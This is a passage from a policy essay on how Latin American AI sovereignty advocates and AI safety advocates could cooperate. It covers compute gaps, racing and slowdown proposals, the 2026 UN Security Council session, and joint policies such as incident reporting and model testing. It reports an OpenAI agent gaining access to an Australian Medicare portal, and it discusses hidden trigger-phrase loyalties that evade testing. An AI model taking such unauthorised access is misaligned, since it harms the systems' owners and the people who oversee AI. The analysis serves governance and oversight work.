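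Relying on Amazon to train a model creates less dependence than relying on it to run one. If a Brazilian institution has the finished weights and its own machines, a dispute with Amazon would delay the next version, but the current one would keep working. The same state government seems less concerned about foreign suppliers in its schools. Santana (2026), in *Usem muito Gemini*, reports that it is spending more than R$90 million in ways that make Piauí's schools more dependent on big technology companies.

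Other Brazilian projects have similar foreign connections. In June 2026 the state-owned Serpro picked MeetKai Brasil for its sovereign-AI programme. The parent company, MeetKai (2026), announced the win from Brasília and Los Angeles, though Brasil 247's *MeetKai Brasil é escolhida pelo Serpro para desenvolver soluções de IA soberana* repeats the company's assurance that it manages, operates and develops its platforms entirely in Brazil. WideLabs, a Brazilian competitor, questioned Serpro's programme, but Queiroz reports in *WideLabs questiona IA soberana do Serpro, mas usa parceria com Oracle* that Oracle is both WideLabs's cloud supplier and its commercial partner. This closely resembles the relationship Rikap describes, in which a cloud company can influence a start-up without buying it.

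Some Brazilian officials now say openly that self-sufficiency is not the aim. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira* that, at a meeting with suppliers for a planned national cloud, officials spoke of mapping foreign dependencies, measuring the risks and making sure the state could keep working. A Serpro manager said the cloud would not be 100% Brazilian. These officials have lowered their ambitions to roughly Noronha's idea of sovereignty as a relative ability to decide, which gives them no reason to race anyone.

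### How far behind they are

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. About two are needed to process the token, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Training Soberano 1, with 30 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, or about 5,500 times as many. xAI has since released a newer model. At the speed that Davidson and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, a thousand of these chips could train Soberano 1 in about 31 hours but would need nearly 20 years to train Grok 4.

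The calculation assumes that the builders trained Soberano 1 from scratch and went through the data once, and neither is certain. The Brasil 247 column says only that the data set has reached 500 billion tokens. The builders may not have started from scratch. In November 2025 the largest Portuguese-only models trained that way had 2.4 billion parameters, according to *PoETa v2* (2025), a paper on testing such models, and Soberano 1 would be more than twelve times that size. Adapting a foreign model is also common. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes several Portuguese models that began as foreign ones, such as GAIA, whose developers trained Google's Gemma further on about 13 billion tokens.

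The conclusion doesn't depend much on these assumptions. If Soberano 1's builders trained on the data three times, the gap would shrink to about 1,850 times. If they adapted a foreign model, they may have needed fewer than 500 billion tokens, with the foreign developer having done the rest of the work. LatamGPT's 8 terabytes of text might come to 2 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on it once would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, about one six-hundredth of Grok 4's total, not counting Meta's work on the base model.

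Training computation, though, is a poor guide to how good an adapted model is. A team in Brasília could download a very capable Chinese model and train it on Brazilian law with a tiny fraction of the computation used to build it. Brazil would have a strong model without advancing the frontier. Any danger in the model itself would come mostly from the original developer's decision to publish the weights, since thousands of other teams could download them too.

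### Whether they are racing

On these figures, LatamGPT and SoberanIA are not racers in the model's sense. They are too far behind to win, and an improvement to Piauí's crime-reporting service is unlikely to make Anthropic or DeepSeek shorten a safety test. A government that wants an assistant for its clerks also gains nothing from finishing before a rival.

The Brazilian market may be moving away from the race as well. Computer Weekly's *Soberania de IA no Brasil* describes technology managers who are choosing small models, with up to 10 billion parameters, for particular jobs such as checking credit applications or processing contracts. These models are cheaper to run and need fewer specialists.

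Brazil's planned supercomputer is harder to classify. The government wants an AI machine that ranks among the world's top ten, is located in Brazil and does not depend on any single supplier, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026). Universities could share it for years without coming near the frontier, or a president could reserve all of it for one very large model. Lula has given conflicting answers about whether Brazil should compete with the leading powers, so it would help to decide what the machine is for before choosing its chips.

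A safety advocate who wants to reduce racing should probably worry more about the 500-megawatt data centre that OpenAI and Sur Energy are exploring in Argentina than about LatamGPT. The data centre would add capacity for a company already at the frontier, under rules Argentina may not control.

Regional models can still be unsafe in other ways. Soberano 1 could give a teacher false information or misclassify a police report. LatamGPT has no safety evaluation programme, which would be a much more serious problem if its builders switched to a far stronger base model. The builders of both models should fix these problems, but they are separate from racing.

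### The proposals to slow down

Safety advocates want the actual racers to slow down so that safety research can keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer's capability frontier is how powerful its AI is, and its safety range is how powerful an AI it can handle safely. Safety research extends the range, while other AI research advances the frontier. If testing shows that the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer has to hold back. A race makes holding back harder and gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones arrive.

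*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. It warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

In 2026 some of the companies in the race took up the idea themselves. Supporters called it "pacing", as in the titles of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the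 commitment on evaluators.

Later that month Amodei told the UN Security Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). The promise is hard to check because Anthropic decides what is necessary. It also concerns releases, and a company can keep improving models it uses only internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes in its model that competitors can observe a new capability only some time after a company develops it. If the leading companies slowed their releases but not their research, customers would see a pause while those companies moved further ahead.

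### The leaders' lead

The most natural objection from Latin America is that a slowdown led by today's top AI companies would preserve their advantage. This gives those companies a strong incentive to propose one, though they may also sincerely believe in the danger.

The strength of the objection depends on what a slowdown restricts. Suppose the leading governments banned any training run larger than Grok 4's. If Soberano 1's builders doubled their training computation every six months, they would not reach the limit for more than six years, and the ban would help them catch up in the meantime by letting them narrow the gap in computation. A rule that froze every developer at its present level would make catching up harder, as would one that restricted sales of advanced chips to most of the world, like the withdrawn American scheme of January 2025. Either rule would put Brazil at a disadvantage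 even though it had never joined the race.

Even a generous limit on training computation would leave the leading companies with their customers, engineers, data centres and unpublished methods, so their market lead could last much longer than their lead in computation.

The racing model also supports an uncomfortable argument on the other side. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has only a 20% chance of its AI working safely, and one that is 0.8 ahead has an 80% chance. Someone who took the model literally might want the leader to stay well ahead, because a leader with a larger lead can be more careful. On this view, the critics are right that the lead would survive a slowdown, but that lead is part of what makes the slowdown safe.

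But the leader can reach the same level of safety with its original lead of 0.2 if *e* falls from 1 to 0.25, so that the runner-up minds losing less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or discoveries, joining projects and agreeing on common aims. These measures would be much easier to defend in Brasília than a permanent American lead. Still, in the model they make the race safer only if the close competitors take part, so sharing AI's benefits with Peru would be fair but would not calm a race between the United States and China.

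The enmity argument also depends on the leader using its spare time for safety. Davidson and colleagues would point out that a leader far ahead could use that time to take power instead. A large lead reduces the danger of rushed development but increases the danger of a power grab, so many safety advocates have reason to prefer lowering the stakes of the race to widening the leader's lead.

### The United Nations in September

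The UN Security Council discussed these issues on 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France. Altman told the council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and asked for accountable governments to shape them. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* that both he and Amodei wanted the world to keep AI's power from ending up with one company or country.

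Amodei made more specific requests. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious safety incidents.

A sovereignty critic could quote Altman's sentence with approval and still distrust him, because he asked governments to help make the decisions but did not offer to give up any specific decision, such as when to train the next model or whose access to cut off. Critics can still hold the companies to what the essay and the speeches say. Until recently, critics who said AI companies had too much power had to prove it against the companies' denials, but two of the companies' chief executives have now said something very similar at the UN.

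Another executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, argued that the world needed open-source AI more than ever to defend itself. AI agents from OpenAI had attacked his company, and he said it had relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted. Hugging Face hosts open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest too, but his example shows that a slowdown combined with restricted access could leave defenders worse off.

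Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, called the dangers "real and imminent" and said that no member of the Security Council could contain them alone. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow more powerful* identifies him as a co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Lula, one of the region's best-known advocates of sovereignty, defended the same panel before the General Assembly, complaining that "tecno-oligarcas" ignore it. He and Bengio both want governments and companies to listen to a UN body, though Lula is mostly concerned about the companies' power and Bengio about the possibility of losing control of AI.

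The United States rejected a new global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He told governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share good practice. He also offered allies and partners some of the technology's benefits. A day earlier, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that the United States would keep its lead over China and everyone else.

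Sovereignty critics share the American view that each country should develop its own institutions, and many would distrust a global regulator that the great powers controlled. But a Peruvian regulator cannot inspect a training run in Texas. If every country may govern only what happens on its own territory, the countries with frontier developers decide how risky frontier AI will be, and the others have to accept that risk.

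China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would include Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in the discussion as members, but not the rest of Latin America. Colombia and Panama held elected seats on the Security Council, but neither Hürriyet Daily News nor Reuters quoted them in its report on the session. Council members can speak on AI but cannot enforce what they ask for, since the United States and China both have a veto.

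### What Washington and Beijing leave to others

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington the day after the Security Council session. Reuters reported that before the meeting their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Axios reported on 25 September that they had agreed to an incident channel and to regular talks, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

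Two participants may be the right number for talks on reducing the race, because these two countries have most of the frontier developers and two governments can negotiate more easily than 193. An understanding between them could also lower their hostility, which is the remedy implied by the racing model.

In the model, information about rivals can make the race more dangerous, which is a reason for some care in sharing it. If each side learned exactly how close the other was, the side behind could be tempted to gamble and the leader to hurry. An incident channel may avoid this, since it can report that a system escaped its controls without revealing how capable the best system is. Inspectors who check a slowdown would reveal more. But the teams in the model can only react to one another, whereas governments can agree on a minimum level of safety and punish whoever goes below it. Information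 that would be dangerous in an unrestrained race could therefore make an agreement between governments possible.

The channel does much less for everyone else. If an American AI system broke into power companies around the world, Washington might warn Beijing within the hour, while the operator of Chile's grid found out only when its equipment failed. The two powers could also agree on a level of risk that suits them. A government that believes it is winning might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a lasting advantage, while Paraguay would face the same risk without sharing the advantage.

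Latin American governments have a little influence over such an agreement. If the United States and China limited large training runs at home, a company could try to train its model in a third country with cheap energy and a friendly government. Argentina might be attractive. The two powers could threaten such a host or stop selling it chips, but a slowdown would be easier to enforce if potential hosts had agreed to it and had something to lose by breaking it.

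### Terms for a slowdown

A country behind the frontier has good reason to ask for a limit on the largest training runs rather than on chips, data or AI development in general. Regional models would be exempt for years, as they would under the compute thresholds safety advocates already favour. The limit should also cover models that companies train for internal use, because if companies promised only to limit releases, the leaders could build an advantage that nobody else could see.

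Customers would need a promise that they could keep using existing models during a slowdown. A hospital in Guayaquil poses no greater risk after a slowdown begins than before, and if it lost its software as a result, its government would be reluctant to consider the next proposal.

Sharing the proceeds is harder to arrange. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the racing model to study one method, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose a company promised 20% of its annual profit above $500 billion, then made a profit of $1 trillion in one year. It would owe $100 billion. If the money were divided among regions by population, Latin America would receive about $8 billion, roughly three times what the region spent on AI in 2023. No company makes that much profit today, so companies can make the promise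 at little cost, which may be the best reason to ask for it now.

Such a promise has to hold until the money exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit-sharing among the ways to reduce racing between nations, but only as a soft commitment, on the grounds that hard ones are probably technically infeasible. Sovereignty critics have heard many soft commitments, so they would find it easier to believe in help that arrives at once, such as computing time for LatamGPT or staff for a public security team, even though it would be worth much less on paper than a share of a future fortune.

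The hardest question is who decides when the slowdown ends. If the leading companies or their governments can end it whenever they like, other countries still depend on their judgement. But a slowdown that can't end without their consent could become the permanent ceiling that critics fear. A limit that expired automatically after, say, two years would reassure countries behind the frontier, but safety advocates would object that the danger might outlast it. As a compromise, the limit could lapse unless a body that included countries without frontier developers voted to renew it, after hearing from the UN scientific panel. The American government would almost certainly reject such a body today. Companies that say San Francisco should not decide alone could still adopt a smaller version of the rule by publishing the conditions under which they would speed up again and letting evaluators from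 several countries judge whether they had met them.

Some Latin American governments might refuse even on these terms. A slowdown could delay better medicines and schools, and a poor country has more to gain from both than a rich one. The country could also lose the bargaining power it has when American and Chinese suppliers compete for its business. How much weight these drawbacks deserve depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows. A minister who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably want faster progress, while one who thinks it is one in ten should probably support a slowdown even if Google and OpenAI keep their lead.

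## Policies and coalitions both groups could support

A government can act without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. Latin America has at least a bill or published proposal for each of five kinds of policy: competition rules, public contracts that a ministry can leave, duties on developers of general-purpose AI, a public testing institute, and international bans backed by audits. All five would benefit both sovereignty critics and safety advocates, though usually in different ways. Most of the examples are from Brazil because its Congress is considering the largest number of relevant bills.

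### Competition rules for digital markets and cloud

On 3 December 2026 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed PL 4675/2025, a government bill on competition in digital markets, by 311 votes to 160 (Diário de Pernambuco, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, 2026). The Senate still has to consider the bill before it can become law (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*).

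The bill would create a unit inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to watch the largest digital companies. Cade could designate a company as systemically relevant and then impose duties on it. Tribuna do Paraná's *Deputados aprovam regulação econômica de big techs no Brasil* lists the main duties, including free tools for taking data elsewhere, interoperability (making rival systems work together) and advance notice of mergers too small to report under the usual rules. Designated companies could not tie products together or favour their own. iG (2026) reports that Cade could also act on cloud services, which is why the bill matters for AI.

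To qualify, a company needs revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil. It also has to meet six conditions, set out in O Liberal's *Câmara rejeita destaques e conclui votação de PL dos mercados digitais*:

- It operates in more than one multi-sided market, meaning one that connects different groups, such as buyers and sellers.
- It has substantial market power linked to network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it.
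- It is vertically integrated or active in neighbouring digital markets.
- Other businesses depend on it.
- It controls a significant amount of personal or commercial data.
- It operates in a market that competitors find hard to enter.

An earlier version required only four of the six conditions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably still qualify, but their clouds are a harder case. The duties Cade imposes must relate to the products it names, so if it named only Google's app store, a ministry that rents Google's servers would gain nothing. Cade would have to name the cloud and show that the company meets the conditions in that business. That should be easier for a cloud with a marketplace for other companies' software than for one that only rents out machines.

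A company that mainly sells a model through an API might escape the bill, since its customers are all of one kind and many can switch quickly. But OpenAI evidently considers the bill relevant, since it belongs to Conselho Digital, an industry group that wants tighter limits on Cade's powers. The arrangements Rikap describes between cloud companies and start-ups might also escape, because they involve no merger.

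Sovereignty critics would gain the most from this bill, because it would make leaving a supplier cheaper. The smaller benefit for safety advocates is that customers could drop a model that proved faulty. Safety advocates would give up almost nothing, since moving a ministry's records between clouds does not add a competitor to the AI race. Critics who want popular sovereignty would have to accept a remedy that helps Brazilian companies more than it helps workers. The national federations of banks and of industry came to support the bill after changes to the text, which suggests that they expect their members to benefit or at least not to lose.

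Technology companies oppose the bill. Alai, an association that includes Google, Meta and Amazon (unrelated to the magazine that published Morozov), warns of higher costs and legal uncertainty. The opposition Liberal Party feared interference with social media, although the bill now forbids Cade to regulate content moderation. The Chamber rejected an amendment that would have required a final conviction before Cade could designate a company, which would have made enforcement very slow. It also rejected an amendment from the left-wing party Psol that would have stopped companies charging for interoperability, so a customer could have the right to connect a rival's system and still find it too expensive.

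### Contracts a ministry can leave

Cade might take years to deal with a single company, while a ministry can change the terms of its next contract. Luca Belli, a legal scholar in Rio de Janeiro, argues for using the state's purchasing power in CGEE's *Soberania Digital no Brasil*. CGEE is a research centre linked to Brazil's science ministry. Staff from both worked on the note, but it attributes the opinions to Belli alone, so it is not government policy. CyberBRICS, Belli's research project on the digital policies of the BRICS countries, has published the summary.

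Like Noronha, Belli distinguishes digital sovereignty from self-sufficiency. He argues that the American government helped build the country's cloud industry by being a large, dependable customer and using rules that favoured domestic suppliers. The European Union now has a framework for assessing cloud providers that bid for public contracts, but Belli thinks Europe shows the limits of regulating without an industrial policy.

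He borrows the idea of weaponised interdependence, in which a country or company that controls a central point in a network can exploit everyone who depends on it, by watching what passes through or by cutting them off. He thinks Brazil can reduce both dangers through open standards, free software, models that outsiders can audit, and computing under Brazilian jurisdiction. He also cites criticism that India's public digital systems concentrate power in a few state and semi-state bodies with limited accountability. A Brazilian national cloud could concentrate power in the same way.

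Both groups could support AI contracts that give a ministry three rights. An exit right requires the supplier to return the ministry's records and the history of the system's decisions in a usable format, and to help during a fixed handover period. Portability means the ministry's other software can work with a different model. An audit right lets the ministry or a body it appoints test the system, read its logs and learn in advance when the supplier plans to change the model. The contract could also include a yearly rehearsal in which staff work without the system for a day.

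Safety advocates should value the rehearsal most, because it would show whether people in the office can still do the job. Sovereignty critics get better protection against a supplier that raises its prices or has to obey a foreign order, but they would have to accept limits on audits of the most powerful models. If every ministry's audit right included the weights of a closed frontier model, hundreds of offices could leak them, so these audits would have to rely on tests and logs, or on inspection at the developer's premises.

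The Rede pela Soberania Digital, whose campaign began with public contracts, already wants a ban on contracts that lock customers in. The officials planning Brazil's national cloud want to map foreign dependencies, which is a first step. Suppliers might charge more for contracts without lock-in. If prices rose by 3%, the R$10.36 billion of purchases that Silva and colleagues counted would have cost about R$310 million more. But a ministry that can credibly threaten to leave may also get a lower price next time.

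Small buyers are the bigger obstacle. A town of 20,000 people is not going to negotiate with Microsoft, but it could use standard clauses written by the federal government, perhaps with a rule that withholds federal money for any system whose contract omits them.

### Duties on general-purpose models

PL 2338/2023, Brazil's general AI bill, is more ambitious but has stalled. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies received it in March 2025. On 5 November 2026, a special committee was still waiting for the opinion of Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the text, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). An automated newsroom system produced that article, but it relies on the Chamber's own record. As of early December, no further step was publicly known.

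The delay has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. In June, TNOnline's *Trancamento da pauta na Câmara e falta de acordo com Senado travam* reported that an urgent government bill on working hours was blocking the Chamber's agenda, that the two houses had not reached an agreement, and that party leaders disagreed about adding tax breaks for data centres. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the elections. If the Chamber changes the text, it goes back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if the government published it in mid-2027, companies would have until mid-2029 to comply with most of it.

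The Brazilian bill puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. According to DataGuidance (2024), the bill defines this risk by a model's effect on individual and social fundamental rights. The European Union's AI Act instead defines it by a model's capabilities, which it presumes are high when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Brazilian definition suits a lawyer whose client lost a benefit because of a biased model, but it suits a safety advocate less well, because a model could become very good at attacking power grids months before it violated anyone's rights.

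Some of the bill's duties would help both groups. A Senado Federal record describes technical documentation and instructions that companies building on a model can understand. These could show a firm in Recife what its foreign supplier has and hasn't tested. But senators also weakened the bill. Brasil de Fato reports that the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, deleted an article that would have placed a duty on developers before they commercially released a system, and removed risks to the democratic process from the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk.

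Safety advocates could ask the Chamber to add large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control to the definition of systemic risk. Ribeiro would be sympathetic. At a conference on 11 November, he mentioned that leaders of large AI companies were worried about the "risco de perda de controle" (risk of loss of control), according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He also wants rules that regulators can update often. Sovereignty critics could agree without giving up much, though the amendment would delay the bill by sending it back to the Senate.

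The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a group of more than 50 civil society organisations, would be an obvious ally. It has followed the debate on AI regulation since 2020, according to its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), and has sent the committee proposals on how the bill classifies risks.

Many Brazilian companies fear being regulated out of the market. Alisson Possa, a professor of digital law quoted in Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso*, wants the law to come with support for domestic technology, so that global companies cannot use restrictions to block Brazilian ones. Congress could address part of this concern by applying the strictest duties only above a compute threshold.

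PL 762/2026, a narrower rival introduced in February and attached to the same debate, focuses on sectors where a mistake can kill people or deprive them of rights or essential services, as Diniz and Redondo (2026) explain in *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro*. It might pass more easily, but a law organised by sector could leave a gap around general-purpose developers, whose models end up in every sector. Both groups therefore have a reason to prefer the stalled bill.

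### Prompt notice of incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report about the incident in September.

Australia is a close American ally, and the Financial Times listed it among the countries with members in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It still waited about three months to be notified of the intrusion. Bolivia or Guatemala would have little reason to expect faster notice. Unless Australian officials had spotted the intrusion themselves, they could not use those months to check what the agent had reached, close the route it took or warn other agencies. This is a serious loss even if the intrusion was harmless, because the government did not make that judgment itself.

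PL 2338 includes a duty to report serious incidents, but it might not have helped in a case like this. The Rio Times notes that it is unsettled whether the bill applies to American developers. An agent that a company runs only in its own tests may never have been on sale in Brazil, so the company could argue that Brazilian law does not apply. Brazil's data-protection authority already gives organisations three working days to report serious data breaches, but that duty falls mainly on whoever holds the data, such as a hospital, which cannot report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

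A useful rule would require the developer to notify the country where the affected system is, whether or not the AI was on the market there. The developer could send a short warning to a national cybersecurity team within, say, 72 hours and a fuller account later. The first warning should stay confidential because early reports would sometimes be wrong, and a published one could teach attackers the same route. The deadline would have to run from when the company finds out about the incident. That gives a careless company some reason not to look, so the rule would also need to require companies to keep logs and check them.

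Reporting of serious AI incidents should be the easiest policy for sovereignty critics and safety advocates to support together. Critics would get information about their own country's systems without having to ask for it as a favour. Safety advocates would get a record of AI systems acting outside their instructions, including cases that developers might prefer not to disclose. Amodei has already asked the Security Council for international reporting of such incidents. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is for warning each other, so countries outside the talks still need a legal right to receive reports.

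Until such a right exists, governments can write a weaker version into contracts. If Chile's health service bought a model from OpenAI, it could require the company to notify it of any incident that affected Chilean public systems, including incidents caused by other OpenAI products. This would not protect governments that buy nothing from the developer.

### A public institute that tests models

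Someone in the region has to be able to evaluate these reports and check developers' claims. CEBRI and ITS-Rio have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute in Brazil, which is the closest thing to a plan but is still only an idea.

Testing through an API would be cheap. If a model gives dangerous advice in one out of every 1,000 Portuguese conversations of a certain kind, an institute that ran about 3,000 independent test conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because the chance of seeing none is 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. If each conversation used 500 tokens in each direction, the API charges would total $72 at the starting prices of the current version of Mythos. Most of the money would go to people who know which conversations to try and can judge the answers.

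This method works for ordinary faults, which are the kind most users will encounter. It would almost certainly miss a hidden loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase, since nobody would think to include the phrase in a test. To look for such a loyalty, the institute would need access to the model's inner workings. Brazil would have a better chance of getting that access by asking jointly with other countries, or by making it a condition of very large public contracts.

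Sovereignty critics would get evidence that comes from neither the seller nor its government. They might object that Brazilian approval would make dependence on foreign models more respectable, which would be a fair objection if the institute only tested foreign products and never compared them with local ones. Safety advocates would gain permanent jobs for researchers who now move between short courses and hackathons, but those researchers would have to spend much of their time on benefits systems, schools and discrimination. MiJaBench suggests that this time would not be wasted, since it found faults by studying the same refusals that are supposed to prevent more serious misuse.

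The "opportunities" half of the institute's double purpose probably helps win a finance minister's support, but an office that promotes AI may hesitate to publish embarrassing results about it. Multi-year public funding and a right to publish without a minister's permission would help. Brazilian money would also remove the suspicion that follows grants from abroad.

### Red lines and independent audits

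Among regional documents, Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026) comes closest to combining the two agendas. It was written for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It refers to "our region", but no government signed it.

Globethics, an international ethics organisation, coordinated the paper through its Latin American centre, and its AI ethics manager, Paola Galvez Callirgos, edited it. The centre consulted 30 organisations and universities in ten countries through a survey, a webinar and a meeting at a ministerial summit. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final version, including CENIA, which coordinates LatamGPT, and four groups from Ecuador. One endorser, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is based in Washington, and six of the eleven individuals who signed have ties to it. Neither the Rede pela Soberania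 Digital nor any of the region's main AI safety groups is among the endorsers. The paper therefore presents the considered view of a respectable network, but it does not represent Latin America as a whole.

The signatories want states to ban seven kinds of AI system, with no exceptions for purpose or user:

- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass biometric surveillance and remote identification in public
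- social scoring
- predictive policing based on profiles
- sorting people by race, gender, beliefs or similar traits from biometric data
- emotion recognition in work, schools, migration and policing
- systems that decide on matters such as credit, benefits or justice without real human oversight or a way to appeal

Safety advocates who worry about power concentration should find several of these familiar, starting with the weapons that would let someone stage a coup without soldiers. The last ban would also slow one form of gradual disempowerment, because officials would have to keep making decisions themselves, or at least be able to overrule automated ones.

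None of the seven red lines directly forbids an AI system that could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. The signatories give priority to harms that have already happened, "without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models", and ask for accountability rules for frontier systems and for agents. A safety advocate could add a red line about loss of control without removing any of the others. The signatories would then have to defend a ban that many of their members' constituents have never thought about. It may also be harder to enforce than the others, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control.

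The audit proposals are more practical. The signatories want laboratories in the region that test systems with local data, accept one another's results and cooperate with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so that governments rely less on what developers say about themselves. They also want independent regulators that can audit and punish, and a power to suspend or withdraw systems that violate rights.

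Enforcement is the weak point. The paper proposes a binding treaty with a monitoring body, but the United States has already rejected new global governance structures. Countries could start by banning these uses at home and in public purchasing, which needs no American consent. Some governments may not want to, since several already use facial recognition and a ban with no exceptions would take it away from their police.

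### Who could act together

No coalition of the two groups exists yet. Some of the organisations that could form one do.

| Possible coalition | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's sovereignty network and safety researchers | Rede pela Soberania Digital, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, AI Safety Brazil, CEGIA and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with no known joint project | Joint work on bills, contracts or tests |
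| Latin American governments | eLAC (the regional digital agenda that ECLAC coordinates), ministerial summits on AI ethics | Shared computing, a regional fund, joint purchasing of AI |
| Middle powers | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the UN scientific panel, neither of them limited to middle powers | A bloc that bargains over notice, testing and continued access |

A joint test of a public-sector AI product would be the cheapest of these proposals to start. The Rede pela Soberania Digital knows public contracts and has supporters in Congress, while the safety researchers know how to make a model fail. Together they could test one AI product that Serpro sells in Portuguese, find out which foreign companies it depends on, and publish both results together. The network would have to accept that a Brazilian-owned system might do badly, and the researchers would have to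 spend months on a product that poses no danger to humanity. If the partners disagreed over who paid, they would still learn more about the distrust between them than anyone knows now.

Governments could get better terms by buying AI services together. The Pan American Health Organization has pooled countries' vaccine orders since the late 1970s, so small countries can buy at the same price as large ones. AI services are harder to pool because each has to fit a ministry's records and laws, but governments could negotiate the general terms together and leave the details to each buyer. Small countries cannot get terms like the exit, audit and notice rights above on their own.

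Latin America has some bargaining power as a customer. Diniz and Redondo, citing OpenAI's own data, report that Brazil is the third-largest user of ChatGPT, with about 215 million messages a day, and the second-largest market for developers who use the company's API. But governments don't control most of that use, and a president who threatened to cut off a chatbot used by 50 million people would probably fail to win public support. Public contracts are a smaller but more credible source of pressure.

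Shared computing would be more awkward. Brazil has most of the graphics processors that the regional index counted, so in the short term other countries in a regional system would mostly be using Brazilian machines. A Paraguayan official could reasonably ask Brazil for the same exit rights they would ask of Amazon.

Middle powers, countries with economic weight but without the leading frontier developers, would have the strongest position if they could stay united. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use, and Chile and Brazil have important minerals. Belli's point about central positions in a network applies to these countries too. But threatening to withhold any of this would invite retaliation and hurt their own exporters. They should probably begin with a modest step,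 such as promising to pass on any incident warning one of them receives, as Australia could have done in September.

For safety advocates, a bloc of this kind could speak to the US and Chinese governments on behalf of people who face the risks of advanced AI but whose countries aren't racing to build it. Safety advocates would have to accept that some members might eventually want a frontier model of their own. Sovereignty critics would have to share decisions with richer countries, including Japan and Germany, whose interests are often closer to America's than to Peru's.

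### Trade pressure and a divided region

Any of these coalitions would have to deal with trade pressure from the United States. In a July 2025 letter to Lula announcing a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, President Trump complained of attacks on the digital trade of American companies. Days later the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments, among other subjects, under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows retaliation against unfair practices.

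This makes competition rules the most diplomatically risky of the five policies, since most of the companies that Cade might designate are American. The pressure did not stop the Chamber from passing PL 4675 with nearly two-thirds of the votes cast. But the Senate could still weaken the bill, and coffee and beef exporters may care more about tariffs than about cloud contracts. Incident reporting requirements and a testing institute are much harder to describe as attacks on American trade, especially if the same rules apply to Chinese companies.

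Latin American governments differ in how closely they align with the United States. Under a trade framework announced in November 2025, Argentina agreed not to discriminate against American digital services. It could still require every supplier, foreign or local, to offer exit rights, but it would have trouble joining a regional policy that openly preferred Latin American companies. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador also belong to the US-led Pax Silica, but Brazil does not. In March 2026, Trump launched the Shield of the Americas, a coalition against drug cartels made up of friendly governments in the region. It does not include Brazil, Mexico or Colombia.

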